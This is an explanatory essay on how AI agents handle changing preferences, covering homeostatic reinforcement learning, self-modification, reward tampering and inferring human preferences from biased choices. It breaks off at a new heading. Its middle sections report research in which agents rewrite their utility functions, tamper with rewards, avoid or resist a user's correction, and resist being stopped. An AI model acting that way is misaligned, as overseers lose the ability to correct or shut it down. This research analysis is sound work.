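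Agents that can change their preferences may also need their surroundings to stay the same. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied both the rewards and the layout of a small grid world. Agents that had trained without rewards adapted to new ones in a layout they knew, but failed when the layout changed. The alternative was meta-learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks until it can learn a new one within a few attempts. Meta-learning became more reliable as the training grew more varied, but the agents had to practise on many reward functions before they could handle a new one.

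## Should an agent judge its future by present or future rewards?

When an agent that can predict its own future state makes a plan, it can value tomorrow's water by what the water is worth to it today or by what it will be worth when the agent drinks it. This choice arises for agents whose rewards depend on their needs and for agents that can change what rewards them.

### How needs become rewards

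In homeostatic reinforcement learning, as with the agent that was short of food and water, an outcome earns reward by bringing the body's levels closer to their ideal values. Keramati and Gutkin call each ideal value a set point, and the distance from the set points the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

Of the several ways to measure the distance, adding the squared shortfalls makes the arithmetic easiest. Suppose a hungry agent is 5.5 units short of food and 2 units short of water. A drink that supplies one unit of water cuts the squared shortfall from 4 to 1, so it earns a reward of 3. A loaf that supplies one unit of food cuts the squared shortfall from 30.25 to 20.25, so it earns 10. If the agent is later 1.5 units short of food and 5.5 short of water, the loaf earns 2 and the drink earns 10. These four rewards are the values that bread and water had for the lever-pressing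 agent in its two states, and one unchanging drive function produces them all. If the agent drinks when it needs no water, it overshoots the set point and earns −1.

An agent that earns reward by relieving thirst does better to drink now than to get thirstier first, provided it discounts later rewards. Suppose it is 2 units short of water and can drink its fill. If it drinks now, its drive falls from 4 to 0 and it earns 4. If it waits one step, until it is 5.5 units short, it loses 26.25 as its drive rises and then earns 30.25 by drinking, which also comes to 4. With a discount of 0.9, waiting earns only −26.25 + 0.9 × 30.25, or about 0.98, so the agent drinks now. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result that, when later rewards count for less, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted total of the drive lowest. Without discounting, total reward depends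 only on the first and last levels of the drive, so the agent could come close to dying of thirst in between without earning any less.

In the original framework, an agent that does nothing never gets hungrier. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, made it more realistic by letting the body's state change even when the agent does nothing. Their simulated agent lives in a square room with two resources. It gets tired both from moving and from going without sleep, and it has to learn how its body changes. Such an agent's needs will change whatever it does, so it has good reason to anticipate those changes.

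### Packing water and learning to hum

An agent that looks ahead can add up its future in two ways. Under the future-reward rule, it uses the planner's formula from earlier and judges each outcome by the state it expects to be in at the time. Under the present-reward rule, it judges every later outcome by its state now, s₀:

u(c₀,s₀) + γu(c₁,s₀) + γ²u(c₂,s₀) + …

In the formula for projection bias, the present-reward rule sets alpha to 1 and the future-reward rule sets it to 0. A person with a high alpha is wrong about what she will want. An agent that follows the present-reward rule, however, may predict exactly how thirsty it will be and how rewarding water will be then, and still ignore that prediction because its designers built it to.

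Suppose the agent is hungry today and will be thirsty tomorrow. Water is worth 3 to it now and will be worth 10 tomorrow, and carrying the water gives it a reward of −4. Without discounting, packing the water is worth 3 − 4 = −1 under the present-reward rule, so the agent leaves it behind and goes thirsty. Packing is worth 10 − 4 = 6 under the future-reward rule, so the agent takes the water.

Now suppose the agent can also alter itself so that humming, which currently gives it a reward of 0 and benefits no one, will give it a reward of 20. The effort of making the change has a reward of −1. Under the present-reward rule, the change has a total value of −1, so the agent declines. Under the future-reward rule, the total is 19, which is more than the value of packing the water, so the agent makes the change and then hums.

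Most designers would want the agent to pack the water and leave humming alone, but neither rule produces both choices. Blending the two rules with some alpha doesn't help much. The agent then packs the water if 10 − 7α is more than 4, which requires an alpha below about 0.86, but it refuses the humming only if 20(1 − α) is no more than 1, which requires an alpha of at least 0.95. If the penalty for the change were 5 instead of 1, an alpha of 0.8 would give the right answer in both cases, but this depends on the particular numbers, and a slightly more rewarding hum would make the agent choose wrongly again.

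A homeostatic agent can move its own set points, which is a more practical version of the humming option. Suppose it is 5.5 units short of water and computes each drive from its set points at that moment. A drink earns it a reward of 10. If it instead resets its ideal water level to its current level, its drive from thirst falls from 30.25 to 0 and it earns 30.25. It can then keep resetting the ideal level as it dries out, without ever registering a need.

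One possible rule is that the agent should accept changes that will happen anyway, such as thirst, and use its present rewards to judge changes it would cause itself. This rule gives the right answers about water and humming but fails in at least two other cases. If a fault overnight is going to make humming rewarding, the change will happen anyway, yet the agent has no better reason to spend today preparing to hum. And suppose a household robot that gets reward only for bringing bread could learn to get reward for bringing medicine that its user needs. The robot would cause that change itself, so under the rule it would judge the change only by its reward for bread, even though its owner would want it to make the change.

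The difference between these cases lies outside the agent's rewards. Tomorrow's reward for water reflects a bodily need, but a reward for humming does not. Even ordinary rewards can fail to match the need behind them. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals estimate from taste how much a food or drink will help, which would explain why they seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. An agent with rewards like these could forecast them perfectly and still pack saccharin for a long climb. Someone who thinks that satisfying any preference is good, whatever it is for, could reply that the humming agent makes no mistake. But on that view, the agent should make as many such changes as it can and prefer whichever desires are easiest to satisfy.

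### One function for every state

A designer might try to avoid the choice by writing a single function u(c,s) that covers every state the agent could be in, and having the agent always maximise it. The drive function is an example. The agent's rewards vary as it gets hungry or thirsty, but the same function determines them all, so the agent packs the water without any conflict between its present and future rewards.

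The same problem arises when the designer fills in the entry for humming in the altered state. The agent makes the change if the entry is 20 but not if it is 0, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether the altered agent's liking for humming should count, which is the question the function was supposed to settle. The same goes for a set point. If the designer treats it as part of the state s, the agent can gain by moving it. Writing it into u as a constant removes that incentive, but then the agent can't adapt when its needs change. For example, a robot given a new battery with twice the capacity would go on treating a half charge as full.

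Bodies seem to use some of both. Yoshida and colleagues mention a broader view in which the body adjusts its own set points. They also note that an agent with a fixed set point can still be flexible. During an infection, a body may let its temperature rise temporarily because the heat helps restore the immune system to normal, which reduces the total deviation from its set points over time. A designer could get that behaviour from a fixed function if the function covered both temperature and infection. This method is hard to apply to needs that nobody has thought of in advance.

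### The argument for present rewards

Several writers have argued that a capable agent should judge its future by the goals it has now, because judging it by future goals is easy to exploit. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. The utility function is what the agent uses to score events, so it corresponds to u.

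The paper compares three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The paper proves that typing the command, which gives this agent a constant score of 1, is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, those scores add up to 10, and playing chess well cannot earn a higher total. The agent may then care only about surviving to keep receiving that score, which could make it hard to stop.

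An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but it assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself. It is therefore indifferent to the self-modification command and could rewrite or damage itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, and it predicts how it would act after the change. If its score were always 1, it would have no reason to play well and would lose games it now wants to win. Everitt and his co-authors prove that every later version of such an agent will still choose well by the original utility function, so its designers need not add a penalty for self-modification. In the humming case, a realistic agent would refuse the change even if it were free, because it would get no bread if it hummed all day.

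Others had reached similar conclusions. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) shows that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain, judged in this way. It cites Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals because a later version with the same goals is more likely to achieve them.

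Everitt and colleagues point out limits to the 2016 proof. It assumes an agent that knows what each change to itself would do. It also covers only changes to the agent, so the chess player might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the program that reports who won.

### Resisting correction

The realistic agent protects whatever goals it starts with, so if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant its goals to develop as it learned more about what people want, it will have a reason to stop learning.

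It will treat an ordinary need in the same way. Suppose the agent with two levers is hungry today and foresees that it will be thirsty tomorrow. Tomorrow it will press the right lever for water. By today's standard, that is worth 2.7, while pressing the left lever for bread would be worth 8.1. So today it should be willing to give up as much as 5.4 in reward to jam the right lever overnight, forcing its thirsty self to fetch bread. Foresight makes matters worse here, because the rule treats tomorrow's thirst as a corruption of the agent's goals.

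In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) work through the problem in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the reward. The agent can also stand on two other squares that flip the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. The agent's behaviour depends on how it plans.

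| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward and foresees how a change would alter its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward and plans as if its reward would never change | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn the reward its designers intended | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

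An agent that plans as if its reward will never change is safe to correct because it never considers correction, but it is wasteful. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again to make room for diamonds after the user corrects it. It would also leave the water behind, because it plans each day as if it will always be hungry.

The agent that tries to learn the intended reward avoids both faults in the grid world. It treats the right reward as fixed but unknown, and the user's correction as evidence about it. It can therefore prepare for several rewards it might turn out to have, without resisting the correction when it comes. However, its designers must specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. If they get that wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It could also value the information so highly that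 it interrogates the user by force. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination, in which the agent learns the intended reward but plans as if nobody will ever alter its way of learning. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then switch the agent off without resistance.

This is the most promising of these designs for correcting a mistake, but an agent that becomes thirsty isn't correcting one. The hungry agent was right to value water at 3, and will be right to value it at 10 tomorrow when it is thirsty. To handle both mistakes and changes like thirst, the agent would have to learn what water is worth in each state and which changes of state its designers would endorse. This is the single function u(c,s) again, except that the agent learns the entries from evidence. That is an improvement if people can supply the evidence, but they often mispredict what they will want in another state.

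These results come from proofs about ideal agents and examples simple enough to solve by hand, so they show what each rule implies but not how often real systems will behave this way. Designers may also choose a rule without noticing. Everitt and colleagues report analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, naturally take later changes of reward into account, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, naturally ignores them. Trial and error can also prepare an agent for later needs, as with the simulated animal that learned to shiver at a bell, and real animals do something similar. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received a signal and then an alcohol injection each day. At first the alcohol lowered their temperature, but over eight days the drop faded as their bodies learned to respond to the signal in advance. On the ninth day the signal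 came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

### Language models in different moods

A language model doesn't get thirsty, but the text it has just read might function as a similar state if it changes what the model chooses. Researchers have tested this mostly with emotions.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, choices between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10 per cent chance of $100. In a neutral condition, the model nearly always took whichever option paid more on average. It almost never gambled when prompted to feel afraid, however good the odds, and gambled more often when prompted to feel angry, even when the gamble paid less on average.

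These shifts are large, but they may show little about what the model prefers. In the paper's illustration, the model works out that the gamble is better, then turns it down because the user wants it to show fear. That is closer to representing a frightened person's preference than to holding one. So the researchers also altered the model's internal activity directly, by adding a pattern of numbers that encodes an emotion. This produced smaller and less reliable shifts, and the model still responded to how much each option paid. The sad prompt made the model slightly more reluctant to bet on unknown odds, while the internal change for sadness made it less reluctant, as sadness does in people. If both methods had put the model into the same state, its choices should have moved in the same direction.

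Tak and colleagues also asked whether emotion changes a model's preferences or just makes its choices incoherent. If an emotion acts as a state in u(c,s), an emotional model should still choose consistently by its new preferences. Both methods made the models less consistent, and stronger doses had a larger effect, but the drop was modest. The emotions may therefore have changed the models' preferences while also adding some confusion.

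A subtler way of inducing emotion had much less effect. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine a scene that would cause an emotion, without naming the emotion, and then play a card game often used in psychology. The player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run through heavy penalties, and the other two pay $50 and come out ahead. The main experiments used four fairly small models, with 18 runs of each set-up. On average, emotion had no significant effect on play, but anger made some models less sensitive to penalties and sometimes led them to settle on a few decks too early. The gambling result may differ partly because those models were instructed to act afraid, but the tasks also differ, since the card players had to learn from feedback which decks were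 good.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotions affect what a model prefers to do. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then added internal patterns for particular emotions while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. The pattern for "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the pattern for "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, the first shift would raise that to about 77 per cent, and the second would lower it to about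 15 per cent.

This shows that the patterns help cause the model's choices. But the researchers added them only to the words for certain activities, which is more like making one dish smell better than making the diner hungry. They also found no sign that an emotion persists in the model's internal activity, though the model can look back at emotional content earlier in a conversation. A state that lasts from one choice to the next, as thirst does, would be better evidence of state-dependent preferences.

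Reports of emotion are weaker evidence than choices. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety GPT-4 reported, and that mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to its original level. A model could answer an anxiety questionnaire differently without changing any of its other choices.

None of these four studies had a model predict its own choices in another condition or after further training, so they lack the most direct evidence on the choice between present and future rewards. An experimenter could measure an alpha by asking a model in a neutral condition what sure sum it would accept in place of a gamble if it were afraid, then making it afraid and offering the choice. If the model would accept $10 when neutral, predicted $6 and then accepted $2, its alpha would be (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. But asking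 a language model to imagine being afraid is also a common way of inducing fear in it, so the question itself could make the model afraid. A test with further training would avoid this problem, because the experimenter can record the model's forecast before the training changes anything.

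## What does a system learn from people who mispredict their own wants?

To learn u(c,s) from what people order, a household assistant needs a theory of how people choose, because it has to infer from each order what the item is worth to the person. If the theory assumes that people know what they will want later, the assistant will mistake their forecasting errors for their tastes.

### From choices to values

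The usual theory is that people tend to choose whatever is worth more to them, with some random error. For two snacks, the standard formula is

P(fruit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(fruit) − u(chocolate))))

Here β is how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 she picks at random, and at very high values she always picks the better one.

The learner uses this formula in reverse to estimate values from choices. It considers many possible pairs of values for the two snacks, works out how likely each pair would make the observed choices, and favours the pairs that make those choices likely. If β is 1 and a person takes fruit 95 times in 100, fruit is probably worth about 3 more to her than chocolate. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers rewards from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

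Suppose a hungry person orders a snack each morning to arrive just after a large lunch. Her alpha is 0.4, close to what the Amsterdam snack study implied.

| | Fruit | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to her when hungry | 4 | 9 |
| Worth to her when sated | 6 | 3 |
| Her hungry forecast for when she is sated | 5.2 | 5.4 |

The formula for projection bias gives a forecast of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 for fruit and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4 for chocolate. So she orders chocolate, although fruit will be worth twice as much to her when the snack arrives.

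Suppose she also tells the assistant what she would pay for each snack, so that it learns both forecasts. If it assumes her forecasts are accurate, it concludes that chocolate is worth slightly more to her than fruit when she is sated. More morning orders will only make it more confident of this.

An assistant that knows her alpha and her hungry values can undo the error:

u(c, sated) = (forecast − α × u(c, hungry)) / (1 − α)

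This gives (5.2 − 1.6)/0.6 = 6 for fruit and (5.4 − 3.6)/0.6 = 3 for chocolate. Any alpha above 0.04 puts fruit first, so the assistant doesn't need an exact alpha to get the order right. But an assistant that knows neither her alpha nor her hungry values can't distinguish her from an accurate forecaster to whom the snacks will be worth 5.2 and 5.4. With β at 1, both people would order chocolate 55 per cent of the time, so even a thousand orders would not help.

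The assistant can find out whether she is the biased forecaster or the accurate one by letting her choose after lunch. The biased forecaster would take fruit 95 per cent of the time and the accurate one 45 per cent. If she takes fruit five times running, the odds that she is the biased one rise by a factor of about 42.

Until it has such evidence, the assistant can compare how much she would lose from each mistake. She loses 3 if her forecasts are biased and it brings chocolate, but only 0.2 if they are accurate and it brings fruit. The assistant should therefore bring fruit if it thinks the chance that she is biased is more than about 6 per cent.

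Choices in the later state are good evidence of what people want only if people choose well in the moment. If temptation explains why so many of the Amsterdam office workers switched from fruit to junk food, a choice made after lunch may reflect temptation as well as taste.

### Bias or expectation?

Someone with no bias could also give these forecasts. Suppose she knows what each snack is worth to her in each state but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will still be hungry after lunch. Fruit is then worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 to her on average, and chocolate 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4. The arithmetic is the same as for projection bias, except that alpha is now the probability that her state won't change. If she is right about that probability, chocolate is the better order.

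This is a case of a general problem in economics. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, consider people who may value an outcome differently depending on which event occurs. They show that such a person's preferences can fit expected utility theory without fixing a unique set of probabilities. Each event contributes its probability times the utility of the outcome in that event, so halving the probability and doubling the utility leaves every choice the same.

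Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates the problem with a case famous among decision theorists. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. He is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks her chances are, and a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets on the result. But losing her would change what money is worth to him. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, and money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He will then bet as if she had a two-thirds chance of surviving.

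Baccelli concludes that any complete solution to this problem has to use preferences that go beyond choices, such as hypothetical ones. Decision theorists recognise an exception when a person can influence which event occurs, because what she would give up to make an event more likely provides separate evidence.

The assistant is in a better position than the decision theorist because lunch happens every day, so it can record how often the person is still hungry afterwards. If she almost never is, she has misjudged either her future hunger or her future tastes, and in both cases she would be better off with fruit. The only other possibility is that she is the accurate forecaster with values of 5.2 and 5.4.

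### Any preference can fit any behaviour

So far we have assumed that people try to get what they want. Without that assumption, the problem becomes much worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

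A person who orders chocolate might want it and be good at getting what she wants. She might hate it and always do the opposite of what would please her. Or she might want nothing and order chocolate by rote. All three explanations fit everything she will ever do, so watching her in more situations can't rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the last two explanations as contrived by choosing the simplest one, as a scientist normally would. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning a planner and a reward function into their opposites takes only a few extra symbols, so the explanation that she hates chocolate is about as simple as the explanation that she likes it. The explanation that she wants nothing is among the simplest, because it requires only a description of her behaviour. A realistic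 explanation is longer because it must also specify each of her biases and how strong it is.

They prove the first two claims for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and support this with examples. For example, it is hard to say exactly how much an irrelevant number will affect what someone pays for wine.

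People can still learn what others want, and they often agree in their judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn all of these assumptions by observation. They call such assumptions normative. The method of letting someone choose after lunch relies on the normative assumption that people usually choose well among things they will get immediately, which is plausible for fruit but not for cigarettes.

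### Building biases into the model

Computer scientists have tried supplying the missing assumptions by hand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who discount the future hyperbolically, so that an outcome after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Such a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. The paper's "naive" planner assumes that its future self will rank the options as it does now, while the "sophisticated" planner expects the change and plans around it.

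In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice's route reveals more about her preferences than her meal does. She must have preferred the cafe when she set out, but not strongly enough to walk past the doughnuts.

The researchers then gave their program data on three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the cafe. A version without these biases inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the cafe trip as random error. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the true split could be even. In any case, agreement with human judges shows only that the program infers preferences as people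 do, and people make mistakes about what others want.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn demonstrators' biases from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, moving around small grids. A neural network inferred the rewards from each demonstrator's movements, and an agent then planned with the inferred rewards. The agent earned 67.0 per cent of the maximum reward on average when the researchers assumed that the demonstrators were optimal, and 79.7 per cent when they assumed that the demonstrators were optimal apart from random error. It earned 89.5 per cent when they instead learned how the demonstrators planned, using some tasks in which the rewards were known.

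The researchers were less enthusiastic than these figures might suggest, because a neural network is an imprecise planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the method that learned from known rewards recovered 86.9 per cent. But the exact calculation recovered only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator made random errors.

Shah and his colleagues also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without knowing any rewards. This scored 86.4 per cent when the network started out as a nearly optimal planner, and 2.6 per cent when it did not. Yet when the demonstrator was optimal, the low-scoring version predicted movements in new grids better, getting 72.4 per cent right against 63.6. This is close to what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The network had learned to predict what the demonstrators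 would do while learning almost nothing about what they wanted, so success at predicting choices is weak evidence that a learner has found the preferences behind them.

### How wrong can the model be?

Nobody will have a perfect model of human bias, so it matters how much harm an imperfect one does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that treating them as rational apart from random error could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. Modelling the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was still better in many cases than assuming random error. Similarly, in the snack example, an assistant that guessed an alpha of 0.2 would underestimate how much she prefers fruit after lunch but would still bring it.

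They also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible sets of preferences, so the learner could not tell them apart. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, which narrowed the possibilities to the equivalent of two.

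Projection bias can help in the same way. If a hungry person accurately forecasts what she will want after lunch, her order reveals nothing about her tastes when hungry. But if she has projection bias, her forecast is partly based on her current tastes, and the assistant can work out what they are. For example, if it knows that her forecasts put a weight of 0.4 (her alpha) on her current tastes and that chocolate is worth 3 to her when sated, a forecast of 5.4 for after lunch implies that chocolate is worth (5.4 − 0.6 × 3)/0.4 = 9 to her now.

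Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a warning and some reassurance. They prove that a model of human behaviour can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very large error about what the person wants. However, their proof builds a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Under a further condition they prove that

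expected squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

Here c measures how sharply the likelihood of a choice depends on the person's preferences. The condition is roughly that a person's tendency to choose an outcome does not fall and then rise again as the outcome becomes more valuable to her. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, though it seems natural for choices between snacks.

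The researchers tested the idea on a spacecraft-landing game, using a program that imitated ten human players. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad, which could mislead a learner about where they were trying to land. As the researchers made their model more like the human players, its estimate of the target steadily improved.

This is less reassuring when people choose in advance. The error on the right-hand side is the one the model would make if it already had the person's true preferences. Given the snack buyer's true sated values of 6 and 3, a model that assumes accurate forecasts would predict that she orders fruit 95 per cent of the time, but she orders it 45 per cent of the time. The assistant does not detect this error because it adjusts the values to 5.2 and 5.4, which makes the model fit her orders perfectly.

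A learner may also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts because she notices only their flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. In the paper's simulations, such mistakes often did no harm, and some kinds cancelled out on average, but at worst the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Similarly, someone who orders lunch while hungry may have failed to think of fruit rather than rejected it.

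Later work estimates both what an agent prefers and how imperfectly it acts on those preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models instructed to have particular priorities. The joint estimates predicted new choices better than estimates of preferences alone. But Shah and colleagues' results show that better prediction doesn't guarantee that the estimated preferences are right.

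### Ratings from another state

Developers train many language models partly on human ratings. Typically, raters compare two replies to the same request, and a separate model learns to give the preferred replies higher scores, often with the formula used for fruit and chocolate. The developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that what such methods learn depends on the rater's whole state of mind, including beliefs, biases and bodily drives as well as her preferences. The methods cannot separate her preferences from these other influences.

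Raters are often in a different state from the people who use the replies. Suppose an unhurried rater values a thorough reply at 6 and a brief one at 4, while a user in a hurry values them at 5 and 6. If the rater chooses the reply she prefers, the system learns to be thorough. Asking her to judge on the user's behalf may not help. If she projects her own state with an alpha of 0.4, giving her own values a weight of 0.4 and the user's 0.6, she will estimate the thorough reply at 5.4 and the brief one at 5.2, and still choose the thorough one.

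If the user were desperate and valued the replies at 2 and 7, the rater would estimate 3.6 and 5.8 and choose correctly. Telling raters to imagine the user could therefore work in obvious emergencies but fail when the user's state is closer to the rater's. Hiring more raters won't remove the error if they all work at quiet desks, because they will err in the same direction.

An alpha measured on snacks or mugs does not show how large this error is for ratings. Raters may plausibly project their current preferences onto others, since people in Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's experiments did so.

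### Long sessions and little pleasure

Online platforms usually learn from people's behaviour while they use the platform, instead of from ratings, so they avoid the forecasting problem but not the problem of temptation. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

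They model a user as two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead, while system 1 reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to system 1, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. While it does, an item is worth v on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing to it. Every item also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The averages for a visit are

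items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers what she watches after she would rather have left. If q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1, she wants five items on average, and they give her a net benefit of 5.

| p | Items viewed | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
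| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

At any higher p, a visit would do her more harm than good, so she stays away. A platform that raised p and watched only the length of visits would see steady improvement until she suddenly quit. Her visits would be longest, averaging ten items, at the point where the platform is worth nothing to her. Better content could also produce visits of that length. With p at 0 and q at 0.9, she would view ten items and gain 10, so the platform can't tell from the length of her visits which has happened.

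Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so greed doesn't cause the failure. They also assume that the user's actual preferences are those of system 2 (a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense) and that she can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to her. Research on hot and cold states casts doubt on that last assumption. Suppose p is really 0.9 but, before opening the app, she thinks it is 0.8. She expects to gain 1 but loses 4. She may therefore keep visiting even though it harms her, and the platform would not get the warning that her quitting would have given.

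The paper suggests several ways to get better evidence. A platform can ask people how long they want to spend on it and compare the answer with how long they stay. In the example, someone wants five items but views nine, and the four unwanted items imply that p is 0.8. The platform can also check whether people still visit as often when their visits get longer. Or it can add a break, which gives system 2 a chance to end the visit. If many people leave at the break, system 1 was probably keeping them there.

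### Getting better evidence

The most direct remedy for projection bias is to observe people in every state that matters, so that the learner doesn't need their forecasts. But the learner has to record which state each choice came from. If half the choices came from hungry people and half from full ones, an assistant that pooled them without labels might value fruit at 5 and chocolate at 6, and would bring everyone chocolate. Hunger is fairly easy to guess from the time of day, but a learner may not detect that someone is anxious or recently bereaved.

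Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of what they got handles temptation better. Someone who ate the chocolate because it was there can still say that she would rather have had fruit. The returned coats in the catalogue study are evidence of this kind, since a return reflects the customer's judgment after placing the order.

But people's answers also depend on the state they are in when asked. If the person is hungry again when the assistant asks about yesterday's snack, and she projects her hunger backwards as strongly as she projects it forwards, she will rate the fruit 5.2 and the chocolate 5.4, just as she did when she ordered. The assistant should ask soon after the snack, while she is still full.

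Of the three, only modelling the bias works on choices people have already made in advance, but it needs a value for alpha. The assistant can measure alpha from a person's forecasts and her choices in both states. *HorizonBench* (2026) provides data that could support such estimates for a wider range of preferences, because it asks people to forecast their own ratings for every later survey and then collects those ratings.

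People's feedback can help a learner that has seen only a few of their choices. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people made 20 choices each about moral dilemmas or films. At first, a model that also used their feedback predicted much better than one that used only their choices, but the advantage disappeared as choices accumulated. But feedback on a forecast might contain the same bias as the forecast. If the assistant asks the hungry person whether she really prefers chocolate after lunch, she may well say yes.

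For snacks, an assistant should rely mainly on what people choose after lunch and occasionally ask whether they are glad they chose it, since both are easy to do and a mistake does little harm. For a decision about dialysis, it can't observe the patient's later state before she has to choose. It could correct her forecast with a rough estimate of alpha, or learn from people already on dialysis, although their preferences may differ from hers.

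## How well do AI assistants track preferences that have changed?

An assistant that talks with the same person for months has to track preferences that change more slowly than those driven by hunger. Suppose a woman tells her assistant in March that she loves long walking holidays, and mentions in June that she has had a baby. If she adds that she now wants short trips and a flat with a kitchen, the assistant only has to recall a stated preference. If she says nothing about holidays, it has to infer her present preference from the news of the baby. If she had asked it in March to book a trip for August, it would have had to forecast a preference she didn't have yet. Researchers have often tested whether assistants can recall stated preferences, but they have tested inference mostly on simulated users and forecasting hardly at all.

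### Recalling what someone said

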